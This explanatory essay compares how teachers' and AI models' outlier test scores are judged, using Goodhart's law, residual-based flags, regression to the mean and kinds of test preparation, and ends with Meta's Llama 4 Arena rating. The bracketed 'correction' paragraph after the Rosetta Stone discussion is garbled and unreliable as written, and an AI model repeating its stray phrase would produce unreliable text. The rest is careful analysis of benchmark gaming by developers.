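# One Outstanding Score: Telling Honest Specialization from Gaming in Teachers and AI Models

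## Why does one outstanding score among ordinary ones look suspicious?

In 1982, fourteen students of Jaime Escalante, a mathematics teacher at a struggling high school in East Los Angeles, passed a national calculus exam, and the testing company suspected cheating because their answers were similar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *His Calculus Class Adds Up to Winners*. More recently, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported in *VibeThinker-3B* that their small language model scored 94.3 on a set of competition mathematics problems, level with models more than two hundred times its size. It scored only 70.2 on a test of graduate-level science, where the leading large models score between about 80 and 92.

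People judge teachers and AI models largely by test scores. In both fields, a single score far above the rest tends to draw the accusation that someone raised it without improving the ability behind it, and sometimes the accusation is true.

A *unit* is whatever receives the score, whether a teacher, a classroom, a school or an AI model. A *metric* is a rule for turning what the unit does into a number, such as the percentage of problems a model solves on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI models. The *construct* is the ability or quality that people want the metric to capture. Nobody can observe "good at teaching mathematics" directly, so a school district uses a metric in its place. A metric used this way is a *proxy*. A common proxy for teachers is *value-added*, an estimate of the teacher's effect on test scores after allowing for pupils' earlier scores.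 In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write the distinction between construct and metric as two functions, a goal G and a metric M. Whoever runs the system cares about G but knows it only incompletely, so can act only on M.

*Correlation* measures how closely two metrics move together across units, on a scale from −1 to 1. If two metrics correlate at 0.6 and their relationship is a straight line, teachers who score two standard deviations above average on one will average about 1.2 standard deviations above on the other. (A standard deviation is roughly a unit's typical distance from the average.) Individual teachers scatter widely around that prediction. Even at a correlation of 0.8, the scatter is 60% as wide as that of the raw scores. A *one-metric outlier* is a unit that is extreme on one metric and ordinary on the metrics that usually move with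 it. With correlations like these, some units will always look a little like one-metric outliers.

The suspicion draws on Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know the law in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, which FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* quotes in a glossary for researchers: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, the psychologist Donald Campbell noticed the problem independently and before Goodhart. Campbell's law adds that people have a reason to corrupt the measure: the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it should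 monitor.

Campbell had a case from schooling in mind. In Texarkana, in the United States, private contractors taught struggling pupils for a fee that depended on the pupils' test gains, and the contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. This is *gaming*: raising a score by means that do not raise the construct the score is supposed to show. (Teaching the answers is an easy case; people disagree about where honest preparation stops.)

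### From one high score to an accusation

Someone who suspects a one-metric outlier of gaming usually reasons along these lines:

1. Related metrics share a cause. A teacher who explains things clearly will tend to get better results in several subjects.
2. A real gain in that shared cause lifts all of the metrics.
3. This unit rose on one metric only.
4. So something specific to that metric raised it.

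This reasoning has considerable merit. ASCD's *Better Tests Don’t Guarantee Better Instruction*, an article from an American association of educators, applies the second step to whole states. If dramatic gains on a state's accountability test came from real learning, pupils there should show similar gains on other measures, but gains on high-stakes tests do not appear to carry over to tests with lower stakes. This is a reason to think that *score inflation*, the part of a score gain that does not reflect improvement in what the test is meant to measure, is common. Because the pattern concerns large populations, it is a poor guide to which teachers produced the inflation.

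The third step covers two different comparisons. A teacher has last year's results, so "rose" can mean an increase over time. A newly released model may have no earlier results, in which case "rose" means that it scores higher than other models of similar overall strength. The rest of the argument is the same, but for the new model an analyst has to decide which models count as similar.

It helps to write a score as a sum:

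score = shared ability + something specific to this metric + noise

The other metrics carry information about the first term. If they are ordinary, the shared ability is probably ordinary too, and most of the outstanding score's height must come from the remaining two terms. Step 4 therefore overreaches slightly, since noise alone can produce the excess without any particular cause. Concluding that "the unit gamed the metric" requires a fifth step, seldom stated, which assumes that only gaming can make the middle term large. That assumption is false, because a teacher who is superb at explaining fractions and unremarkable at everything else would also have a large middle term without gaming anything.

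Manheim and Garrabrant's sorting of Goodhart effects leads to the same place. They distinguish four mechanisms by which a metric and a goal come apart:

- **Regressional.** The metric is the goal plus noise, so picking the highest scorers also picks the luckiest, and their true quality will predictably fall short of their scores.
- **Extremal.** A relationship that holds among ordinary cases fails at extreme values, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.
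- **Causal.** The people in charge intervene, and the intervention itself changes how the metric and the goal relate.
- **Adversarial.** Some other agent, with aims of its own, exploits the metric.

Only the adversarial mechanism requires a second party with different aims, and Manheim and Garrabrant connect it with Campbell's law. They argue that the regressional mechanism is unavoidable for any inexact metric. So a gap between a score and what it is meant to measure does not establish that anyone was working against the metric.

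One of their examples also applies to the first step of the suspicion. Suppose two tests correlate across students partly because some students are better at taking tests, and a teacher then trains everyone in test-taking. The students no longer differ in that skill as they did, so the remaining correlation comes from other factors and is likely to be lower than before. Although nobody has cheated, a student's score on one test now predicts the score on the other less well, and an analyst who still relies on the old correlation will expect more agreement than there is.

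### Computing a flag

To quantify the suspicion, an analyst predicts the unit's score on one metric from its scores on related ones. The actual score minus the predicted score is the *residual*. If the residual exceeds a threshold chosen beforehand, the analyst flags the unit.

In an invented district, every primary-school teacher teaches mathematics, reading and science and has a value-added score in each. Scores in every subject have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and each pair of subjects correlates at 0.6. The best straight-line prediction of a teacher's mathematics score is 0.75 times the average of their reading and science scores. (The covariance between mathematics and that average is 60, the variance of the average is 80, and 60/80 is 0.75.) The residual variance is 100 − 0.75 × 60 = 55, so the residuals have a standard deviation of about 7.4. The analyst looks for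 teachers whose mathematics scores exceed the prediction by more than two of these standard deviations, or roughly 15 points.

| Teacher | Reading | Science | Predicted mathematics | Actual mathematics | Residual | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | 7.5 | 9 | +1.5 | no |
| B | −6 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −5 | no |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0 | 5 | +5 | no |
| D | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 21 | +19.5 | **yes** |
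| E | 18 | 22 | 15 | 21 | +6 | no |

D and E have the same mathematics score. E escapes the flag because E's pupils also did very well in reading and science, and D's did not. A flag of this kind responds to how surprising a score is given the others, which is a different matter from how high it is. (The prediction for E is 15 and not 20 because the subjects correlate imperfectly, so the best guess lies closer to the average than the scores behind it.)

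The analyst would flag many more honest teachers with a threshold of one standard deviation, and would miss some real gaming with a threshold of four. No threshold can reveal how D's pupils got their marks, because the calculation uses only three totals per teacher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, ran a version of this on real models, with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Test scores cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so they replaced the straight line with an S-shaped curve:

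score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is a model's overall capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α sets how steeply scores climb as capability grows. The function σ maps the result to between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fit estimates all three quantities from the scores. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on average, which is a respectable fit but still leaves sizable residuals.

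Some of those residuals had a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above its prediction and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues called this "weak evidence" that Anthropic optimizes its models more for code and less for multimodal tasks, and that Google DeepMind does the reverse. They used the word *specialization*, which strictly means a real ability in a narrow domain that the model or person doesn't match elsewhere. Their caution seems right, because "optimized for code" could mean that a model programs better or that its developer trained it on tasks much like the benchmark's, and the residual would look the same in both cases.

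[Correction to the last sentence above: it should begin "Their caution is warranted: 'optimized for code' could mean…"; the words "seems right to me-free readers of the figures too" are a slip and should be deleted.]

The fit uses every score a model has, including the one under examination, so an extremely high score raises the model's capability estimate, which shrinks that score's residual. This matters most for models with few results, and models needed at least four to be included. Many of the scores also came from outside sources that ran different models with different supporting software, so part of a residual can reflect how the source ran the test.

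Teacher D's 19.5 points still need an explanation. Gaming is one candidate, and there are five honest ones:

- **Chance.** D may have had a lucky year, with a class that happened to do well on the day of the mathematics test.
- **Narrow skill.** D may be an excellent teacher of mathematics and an average teacher of everything else.
- **Targeted preparation.** D may have spent more lessons on the topics and question types that the mathematics test covers, and the pupils may have learned real mathematics from them.
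- **Different constructs.** The three tests may measure abilities with less in common than their correlation suggests, so that success in one gives little reason to expect success in the others.
- **Ceilings.** The reading and science tests may have been so easy that D's pupils were already near the maximum and had no room to show what they gained.

Researchers who look for cheating must consider the same alternative explanations. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, searched the test records of Chicago's public schools for classrooms where teachers or administrators had tampered with the results. They looked for jumps in scores that came with odd answer patterns, such as blocks of identical answers across a class, because a jump alone was not enough. They acknowledged that even these patterns sometimes arise by chance.

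Jacob and Levitt also tested one honest explanation. A teacher who concentrates on fractions should produce a class that does surprisingly well on the fractions questions, so they checked whether the suspicious answers clustered within a single topic. The classrooms their method had flagged showed no more clustering than other classes. This check required every pupil's answer to every question, which a table of totals like the one for teachers A to E does not contain.

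## How often does chance produce such a profile?

Teacher D in the invented district scored 21 in mathematics, 3 in reading and 1 in science. Before looking for a cause, an analyst should work out how many teachers would have a profile like D's if nobody had gamed anything and scores varied only by chance around their usual relationship.

The calculation is easiest with two metrics on a common scale. Subtract the average from each score and divide by the standard deviation, so that a unit at +3 lies three standard deviations above average. Call the two standardized scores X and Y and their correlation r. If they jointly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, then

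Y = rX + √(1 − r²) · Z

where Z is a random quantity with average 0 and standard deviation 1, unrelated to X. (The weights give Y a variance of r² + (1 − r²) = 1 and a correlation of r with X.) Among units with the same score x on the first metric, only Z still varies. Their second scores therefore average rx, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

If two scores have a correlation of 0.7, a unit at +3 on the first has an expected second score of 2.1, with a standard deviation of 0.71. An ordinary second score, say below +1, would be at least 1.1 points, or 1.54 standard deviations, below that expected score. About 6% of such units score that low. At a correlation of 0.5, the share is 28%.

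| Correlation | Expected second score | Standard deviation | Share below +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.44 | under 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 1% |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.71 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 28% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 54% |

The last column changes very fast as r changes. An ordinary second score will astonish someone who believes that the two metrics correlate at 0.8 but not someone who believes they correlate at 0.5, so a dispute about a suspicious profile may really be a dispute about r.

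These shares apply to units that have already reached +3, which few do. Across the whole population, the combination of a first score above +3 and a second below +1 occurs in about one unit in 3,200 at a correlation of 0.5, and one in 20,000 at 0.7. (None of these figures is the probability that a flagged unit gamed, which depends also on how common gaming is.)

### Searching through many scores

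The figure of one in 20,000 assumes that the analyst chose the unit and the two metrics in advance. Few accusations begin that way. More often, somebody scans a table of results and picks out the oddest entry.

About 0.135% of normally distributed scores exceed +3. A thousand units with ten metrics each have 10,000 scores, so about 13 will exceed +3 by chance. If the metrics are correlated, the expected number stays the same, but the high scores are concentrated in fewer units.

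How many of those 13 look like one-metric outliers depends on what the analyst compares them with. Suppose every pair of metrics correlates at 0.5. If any single other metric below +1 counts as a contrast, there will be about 28 contrasts, because one high score can be paired with several lower ones. If the average of the other nine metrics must be below +1, only about two cases remain. The second rule is much better, but a critic who shows one high score beside one mediocre score has usually followed the first.

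In the district of teachers A to E, the analyst flagged residuals more than two standard deviations above zero. In a normal distribution 2.3% of residuals are that large, however strongly the subjects correlate, so a district with 1,000 honest teachers would produce about 23 flags in mathematics. Checking reading and science the same way would bring the total to about 68. D's residual was 2.6 standard deviations, and about four in a thousand honest teachers would have one at least that large in mathematics alone.

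Picking out the largest residual guarantees a striking case, since some unit has to come top. If the residuals are independent and normal, the expected size of the largest grows with the number searched:

| Residuals searched | Expected largest, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

An analyst who searches many scores for an outlier can correct for the size of the search by setting a higher threshold for each score. Frazier (2004), in *Increasing the reliability of ipsative interpretations*, described the effect of such a correction when a clinician compares every pair of scores in a patient's test results. To hold the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, the clinician must set the risk for each comparison at 0.03%, so only extreme differences count. The same correction for 10,000 scores raises the threshold from +3 to about +4.4.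 This protects honest units but misses most gaming that raised a score by a believable amount.

Selection also inflates a score when one developer makes many attempts. Imagine ten versions of an AI model, each of which would solve 70% of an endless supply of problems. The developer tests each version on its own random draw of 100 problems. Luck in the draw gives the results a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so the best of the ten will average about 77%. A developer who publishes only that result has a headline seven points above what any of the versions can do. (If all ten versions face the same 100 problems, their luck partly coincides and the gain is smaller.)

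Some school systems have written this kind of selection into their pay rules. *Volatility in School Test Scores* (Kane and Staiger, 2002) reports that by the spring of 2000, forty states were using pupils' scores to rate schools, and twenty of them attached money or sanctions to the results. California planned to spend $677 million on teacher incentives in 2001, with bonuses of up to $25,000 for teachers in the schools with the largest gains. Kane and Staiger argued that people underestimate how volatile such measures are. A school can reach the top of a ranking based on gains just because an unlucky year was followed by a lucky one.

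### What a second test removes

Testing again can distinguish chance from the other explanations, because luck does not carry over from one test to the next. In the previous section, a score was the sum of shared ability, something specific to the metric, and noise. In the invented district, a correlation of 0.6 between subjects implies that shared ability accounts for 60 of the 100 units of variance in mathematics scores. The other 40 are some mixture of stable differences specific to mathematics and noise that changes from year to year.

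D's expected mathematics score next year depends on that mixture. If all 40 units are noise, the best prediction is 6.8. If half are noise, it is 13.9, and if none are, D should score 21 again. (Even in the first case the prediction stays above the 1.5 that reading and science alone would give, because this year's mathematics score is itself some evidence about D's shared ability.)

This fall from an extreme score towards the average is *regression to the mean*. It needs no cause beyond the noise in the first score, so people can easily misattribute it to whatever happened between the two scores. A district that audits its highest scorers and sees their results drop a year later may conclude that the audit deterred cheating, when most of the drop would have happened without it.

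Noise takes up a larger share of a one-metric outlier's gap than of either score behind it. *Reliability* is the proportion of the variance in a score that is stable and would recur on a retest. For two metrics with equal variances and unrelated errors, the reliability of their difference is

(average reliability − r) / (1 − r)

Subtracting one score from another cancels the ability that the two metrics share but keeps the noise from both. Frazier gave an example from a widely used adult intelligence test, whose verbal and performance scores have reliabilities of 0.97 and 0.94. The difference between them has a reliability of only 0.82, which implies that the two scores correlate at about 0.75. Reliability falls much further when the measures are weaker. If two value-added scores each had a reliability of 0.7 and correlated at 0.6, their difference would have a reliability of 0.25, so three-quarters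 of the variation in teachers' mathematics-minus-reading gaps would be noise.

Noise of this kind is large even for individual adults under controlled conditions. In *Implications of Within-Person Variability in Cognitive and Neuropsychological Functioning*, Salthouse gave adults of widely varying ages 16 cognitive tests in three sessions within about two weeks. A person's scores typically varied between sessions by as much as average scores differ between people 15 to 25 years apart in age, so a good deal of a profile drawn from one session would change in another.

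A high score that repeats is less likely to be due to chance, but it could still reflect either a narrow skill or gaming. A teacher who leaks the questions every spring will also have consistently high scores. An evaluator can easily rerun a benchmark on an AI model, but reruns on the same questions average out only the randomness in the model's answers. If the benchmark happens to contain problems that suit the model, that luck will raise its score on every run.

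### One teacher, one class

A value-added estimate from a single class has two sources of noise, and only one shrinks as the class gets bigger. Suppose teachers' true effects have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and pupils' scores vary for reasons unrelated to the teacher, with a standard deviation of 10 points. In a class of 25, averaging reduces this pupil-level noise to 10/√25 = 2 points. Suppose also that events affecting the whole class, such as flu in the week of the test, contribute noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, which averaging over pupils cannot remove.

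The true effects then have a variance of 6.25 and the noise has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8, so 44% of the variation among one-year estimates comes from true differences between teachers. For a teacher with an estimate of +6, the best guess at the true effect is +2.6. If +6 were the average of three years with three different classes, the noise variance would fall to 2.7 and the best guess would rise to +4.2.

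Those numbers are invented, but a test on real records points to the same weakness. In *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2021) applied common value-added models to New York City pupils' height, which teachers cannot plausibly affect. The estimated "effects" of teachers on height varied nearly as much as those on mathematics and reading.

Such a result could arise without any noise if tall pupils had ended up with particular teachers. The abstract of *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* reports no sorting of pupils to teachers by earlier height, but it doesn't rule out sorting on characteristics the researchers could not observe. Bitler and colleagues concluded that the height effects were largely noise. The mathematics effects may still be real, since teachers do teach mathematics. But the experiment undermines the use of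 a wide spread of estimates as proof that teachers differ widely.

Schochet and Chiang (2010), in *Error Rates for Measuring Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models*, a report for the US Department of Education, estimated how often such noise leads to wrong verdicts on teachers in the upper elementary grades. They derived formulas for schemes that test whether a teacher differs from the district average, and their simulations suggested that estimates based on the usual one to three years of data are noisy. A later journal article, *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, puts the likely error rate for comparisons with the average at about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three, so two more years of testing remove less than a third of the errors. Waiting for more data would therefore give a district only limited help in judging whether D's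 mathematics result will last.

### How uneven are ordinary people?

The formulas predict a lot of unevenness, and neuropsychologists have checked how much there is in practice. They test abilities such as memory, attention and reasoning, often to find out whether someone has a brain injury. Their problem is the reverse of the one here, since they have to decide whether one poor score among ordinary ones indicates damage. To do that, they need to know how much scores vary in healthy people.

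The usual measure is the gap between a person's highest and lowest scores, in standard deviations. In *Implications of Psychometric Measurement for Neuropsychological Interpretation* (2011), Donnell, Belanger and Vanderploeg examined 4,371 people who were living independently and had taken 21 measures. About 67% had a gap of three standard deviations or more. Earlier studies found similar results.

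A gap that large is close to what the normal model predicts. For 21 normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.25 between each pair, the average gap between highest and lowest is about 3.3 standard deviations. The average is this large because the highest and lowest scores are always the most extreme of the 210 possible pairs.

Fewer and more similar tests reduce the gap but do not remove it. In *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults*, participants took six tasks measuring planning, self-control and related abilities. The gap was more than one standard deviation for 96% of them and more than two for 52%. Higher intelligence does not remove the gap either. In *Intraindividual neuropsychological test variability in healthy individuals with high average intelligence*, everyone in a small sample of 46 had a gap of at least one standard deviation.

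Donnell and colleagues found that the typical amount of scatter stayed about the same as intelligence rose, contrary to earlier work, and they attributed this to regression to the mean. The further a person's IQ is from the average in either direction, the more their other scores fall back towards the average, especially on tests that correlate weakly with IQ. This is the effect of the rx term in the earlier formula, seen in real test results. We should therefore expect an exceptional unit to look fairly ordinary on a metric that is only weakly related to what makes it exceptional.

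These base rates are a poor defence for Teacher D if quoted carelessly, because a wide gap between scores does not require an outstanding one. A person with scores of +1 and −2 has a gap of three standard deviations. A lone peak at +3 is far rarer than a wide gap, and in the example with ten metrics that correlate at 0.5, about two units in a thousand had such a peak while averaging below +1 on the rest. Most of this research also concerns low scores, because clinicians worry about impairment. *The Other Side of the Bell Curve* (Karr and Garcia-Barrera, 2019) is an exception, giving base rates for high scores on a set of tests of executive function. The subjects in all of these studies are individual adults. The results make it reasonable to expect uneven profiles among teachers and models, but they do not give the actual rate for either.

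### Where the normal model fails

Every percentage in the first table assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, an assumption that is least reliable at the extremes. Real scores may have *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values are more common than the normal curve allows. For example, Student's t with five degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve, puts about 59 of 10,000 scores above +3 when rescaled to the same standard deviation, while the normal curve puts 13 there. The stricter threshold of +4.4 was supposed to give a 5% chance of even one false alarm in the whole search, but with this heavy-tailed curve it produces about twelve false alarms.

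Salthouse found that some people's scores fluctuate much more than others', which is one reason to expect heavy tails. When steady and erratic performers are pooled, the erratic ones produce most of the extreme scores. Class averages also differ in how much they fluctuate, since the average of 12 pupils is noisier than the average of 30. A single threshold for every teacher will therefore flag too many teachers of small classes.

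The evidence on how far real scores depart from the normal curve is mixed. Donnell and colleagues found that many common neuropsychological measures are not normally distributed, and warned that this can make healthy people look impaired. But in *Within-Person Test Score Distributions*, only 3.1% to 4.9% of 327 healthy adults, each with 30 measures, had heavy-tailed scores around their own average. This result is reassuring about the shape of a typical person's profile, but less informative about the tail of one metric across thousands of units, where analysts look for outliers.

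The correlation can also break down among top scorers, but it will look weaker there even when the underlying relationship is unchanged. If two metrics correlate at 0.7 overall and the normal model holds exactly, their correlation within the top tenth on the first metric is only about 0.37, because those units differ so little on that metric. The regression line and the scatter around it are the same, so the 6% from the first table still applies. An analyst who put 0.37 into the formula would get 45% and attribute far too many such profiles to chance.

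A more serious problem arises when the line itself flattens, so that beyond some point a higher score on one metric no longer goes with a higher score on the other. Manheim and Garrabrant described this as the extremal mechanism, and a cap on scores can also flatten the line. If units near +3 behave as though the correlation were 0.5, the share that look ordinary on the second metric rises from 6% to 28%, even though the correlation across all units may still be close to 0.7.

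With enough data, an analyst can skip the formula and count how many past high scorers on one metric were ordinary on the others. But only about 23 of 1,000 units will score more than 2 standard deviations above the mean, and one or two more than 3, so the count will be rough for the extreme scores that prompt the most serious accusations. Some of those past high scorers may also have gamed the metric, which would make gamed profiles look normal.

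## What makes preparation for a test honest or not?

An analyst who wants to know how many past high scorers gamed their metric has to distinguish gaming from honest preparation. This is hard because nearly everyone who faces an important test prepares for it somehow. For example, teachers study past papers, and AI developers choose training data with benchmarks in mind.

*Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) sorts the ways teachers prepare pupils into seven kinds, based on their likely effect on what a rise in scores means. The kinds are shown here with invented examples from a mathematics class.

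| Kind of preparation | Example | Does mathematics improve as much as the score suggests? |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching more | The teacher adds a weekly lesson after school | Usually |
| Working harder | The teacher marks all homework overnight and goes over every mistake | Usually |
| Working more effectively | The teacher finds a clearer way to explain fractions | Usually |
| Reallocation | The teacher moves two weeks of lessons from statistics to fractions, which the test favours | It depends |
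| Alignment | The teacher rebuilds the course around the official standards and the test | It depends |
| Coaching | The teacher shows pupils how to rule out unlikely answers | Rarely |
| Cheating | The teacher corrects the answer sheets | No |

Advocates of test-based accountability hope for more lessons, harder work and better teaching. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, expects all three to produce real gains, at least up to a point.

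Coaching focuses on details that are incidental to what a test is meant to measure, such as the format of the questions or the scoring rules. Koretz mentions a preparation book for the Massachusetts tests that suggested memorizing common Pythagorean triples, which are sets of whole-number side lengths of right-angled triangles, such as 3, 4 and 5. A pupil who knows the triples can answer some questions about Pythagoras's theorem without understanding it. Koretz accepts a little coaching when the format is so unusual that pupils who know the material would otherwise do badly, because it then makes the scores more accurate.

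Teachers can slide from one kind of preparation to another. ASCD's *Teaching to the Test* describes a fictitious teacher, Dee C. Ving, who reads the description of a national test to find out which skills the test covers. The description is too terse and ambiguous to teach from, and she is under heavy pressure to raise scores, so she drills her pupils on test items. She would have preferred to teach the skills, but that doesn't make her pupils' scores any more trustworthy.

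### What the teacher dropped

Reallocation and alignment are harder to judge. Koretz treats a test as a set of elements, each with two weights. The *test weight* is how strongly an element affects the score, and the *inference weight* is how much it matters to the claim people base on the score.

In a hypothetical course, four topics matter equally, but the test emphasizes fractions and omits statistics. The teacher moves some lessons from statistics to fractions.

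| Topic | Inference weight | Test weight | Mastery before | Mastery after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 25% | 50% | 60 | 80 |
| Decimals | 25% | 30% | 60 | 60 |
| Geometry | 25% | 20% | 60 | 60 |
| Statistics | 25% | 0% | 60 | 40 |

The test score rises from 60 to 70, while average mastery of the course stays at 60. All ten points are score inflation, although the pupils really have become better at fractions. Koretz stresses that this kind of inflation requires no error in the results for any single topic. It arises because people let the favoured topics stand for the whole course. (Memorized triples are worse in this respect, since they make the result misleading even for Pythagoras's theorem.)

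If the teacher had taken the time from something outside the course, mastery of statistics would have stayed at 60 and mastery of the course would have risen to 65, so half of the ten-point gain would be real. If people used the score only to choose pupils for a job whose demands matched the test weights, the whole gain would be real, whatever happened to mastery of statistics. To judge whether such a shift of lessons is honest, one has to know what the teacher dropped and what people take the score to show.

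Alignment is not a complete safeguard, even though official standards usually describe things worth teaching. *Does test preparation mean low quality instruction* (Blazar and Pollard, 2017) notes that aligning lessons to tests can improve teaching or harm it, for instance by encouraging superficial, procedural knowledge. Koretz argued in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (2005) that aligning tests with the curriculum does not by itself prevent inflation. In *An Interview with Daniel Koretz* (Eduwonkette, 2008), he listed the belief that alignment is a cure-all among the most common misconceptions about testing. A test samples only a small part of what it covers, so a teacher can still favour the parts that tend to come up. The conclusions people draw from the score are also often broader than any list of standards.

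Moving time between subjects has a different effect. If Teacher D in the invented district took hours from science and gave them to mathematics, the mathematics scores could be accurate, so Koretz sees no bias in claims about pupils' mathematics. The shift might explain D's profile of 21 in mathematics and 1 in science. But it would weaken the claim that D is an unusually good mathematics teacher, since a colleague with the same extra hours might do as well.

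Koretz also points out that if every teacher's scores were inflated equally, the ranking of teachers would not change, even though every pupil's score would overstate what the pupil knew. His own research indicates that inflation is uneven. For AI models, the ranking is often wrong even though the preparation is respectable.

### Preparing an AI model

Most language models begin with *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Developers then usually *fine-tune* them, which means training them further on a smaller set of chosen text.

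Training an AI model on broad material is like teaching pupils more or teaching them better. Training it on a benchmark's own test items is like giving pupils the answers, except that it can happen by accident, because developers collect text from the web, where benchmark questions circulate. This contamination makes a score hard to interpret even when nobody intended it.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this middle ground *training on the test task*. The term means training a model on the same kind of material as a benchmark, without using its test items, and they apply it broadly to any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training. For example, the developers of the Qwen models added instructions and responses to the pretraining data, and the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining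 data to look more like question answering. The developers of Llama 3 and Gemma chose their mix of pretraining data by trying alternatives and comparing the benchmark results.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues start from the premise that this practice is acceptable, or at least unavoidable, because predicting the next piece of a web page is very different from answering a question or reasoning through a problem, and much legitimate engineering aims to close that gap. A developer who trains a model to answer questions is also giving customers something they want.

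Training models on the kind of task a test uses distorts comparisons because developers do it to different degrees and rarely publish their training data. Suppose that models A and B know equally much, but A's developer trained it on 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. A then scores 65% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and B scores 58%. Someone who needs a model to answer such questions straight away should choose A, but would be wrong to conclude that A knows more or that its developer has found a better way to build models. A similar effect appears in real models. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 56 models the same task-specific training, the lead of newer models over older ones almost disappeared.

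Preparation is especially awkward when the construct is the ability to cope with novelty. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, has this aim. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that some entrants in the 2024 ARC-AGI competition trained their systems on large numbers of artificially generated puzzles of the same type, and treats such training as a sign of skill where the benchmark should measure intelligence. As evidence that the systems could solve ARC-type puzzles, their scores were sound. They were weaker evidence of an ability to handle the unfamiliar, because the type of puzzle had become familiar. (Training on puzzles may also improve general reasoning somewhat, so a trained system's score is not worthless as evidence of intelligence.)

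### A causal definition

These judgements all depend on whether the preparation changed the quality the score is supposed to measure. Researchers have made this idea more precise in work on *strategic classification*, the study of scoring rules when the people being scored can respond to them.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, considered a student who divides a limited amount of effort between activities. The evaluator wants to encourage some of them, such as studying, while others merely raise the marks. In a simplified version with invented numbers, an hour of study adds 2 marks to the exam and 1 to the homework, while an hour of copying adds 3 marks to the homework and nothing to the exam. If the exam counts for a share w of the grade, then

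value of an hour of study = 2w + (1 − w) = 1 + w

value of an hour of copying = 3(1 − w)

Studying raises the combined mark more than copying does whenever w exceeds one half. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if some reasonable rule for combining the marks can induce the effort the evaluator wants, a simple weighted sum can too. An evaluator who chooses poor weights is therefore partly responsible for the copying.

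In that model the evaluator decides which activities count as improvement. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) instead distinguishes improvement from gaming by cause and effect. An action is improvement if it changes a cause of the outcome the evaluator cares about, and gaming if it changes only the measured feature. Suppose good writers tend to write longer essays. Padding an essay is gaming because it changes only the length. Reading widely is improvement because it makes the pupil a better writer, who may then write longer essays.

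Miller, Milli and Hardt also proved that designing a rule to reward improvement requires solving a non-trivial causal inference problem. Records may show that long essays tend to be good, but we can't tell from them whether making an essay longer makes it better. Someone who accuses a teacher of gaming faces the same difficulty.

The definition of gaming does not depend on motive. A teacher who has students memorize triples because she sincerely believes in the method is still gaming in the causal sense. Teaching fractions well is not gaming, even if the teacher does it only to earn a bonus. So gaming alone does not justify a charge of dishonesty, which also requires something like a broken rule or a misleading statement about how the unit got its score.

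Many actions are improvement and gaming at once. Imagine a class that works through ten past papers. The pupils practise mathematics, and they also get used to the layout and timing of the paper. If the extra mathematics is worth 4 marks and the familiarity is worth 6, then

rise in score = rise through the construct + rise that bypasses it = 4 + 6 = 10

Under the causal definition, practising with the past papers is neither wholly honest nor wholly dishonest, because only part of its effect, the 6 marks, is score inflation. An analyst could estimate the size of that part by giving the class a test of the same mathematics in a different layout. How much of the 6 counts as inflation also depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If it is supposed to show that pupils can work quickly under exam conditions, some of the benefit of practising the timing is real.

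The division also leaves out what the pupils would have learned from ordinary lessons in the same hours. If those lessons would have added 7 marks' worth of mathematics, the past papers left the pupils 3 marks worse at mathematics than the lessons would have, but with scores 3 marks higher. Practice that seems harmless because it teaches the pupils something can still be a bad use of their time.

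### Llama 4 on the Arena leaderboard

The Arena, a website called LMArena in 2025, rates chat models using visitors' votes. Each visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and announced an Arena rating of 1417, which put it in second place. The rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for chat and did not release. When the downloadable version joined the leaderboard, it ranked about 32nd.

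Tuning a model for conversation improves it if people then have better conversations. Voters preferred Meta's experimental version, so Meta did improve the model if the test is meant to measure what voters like. It is less clear whether the answers became more useful, because they were long and chatty with plenty of emojis, and such features can win votes even when they don't help the user.

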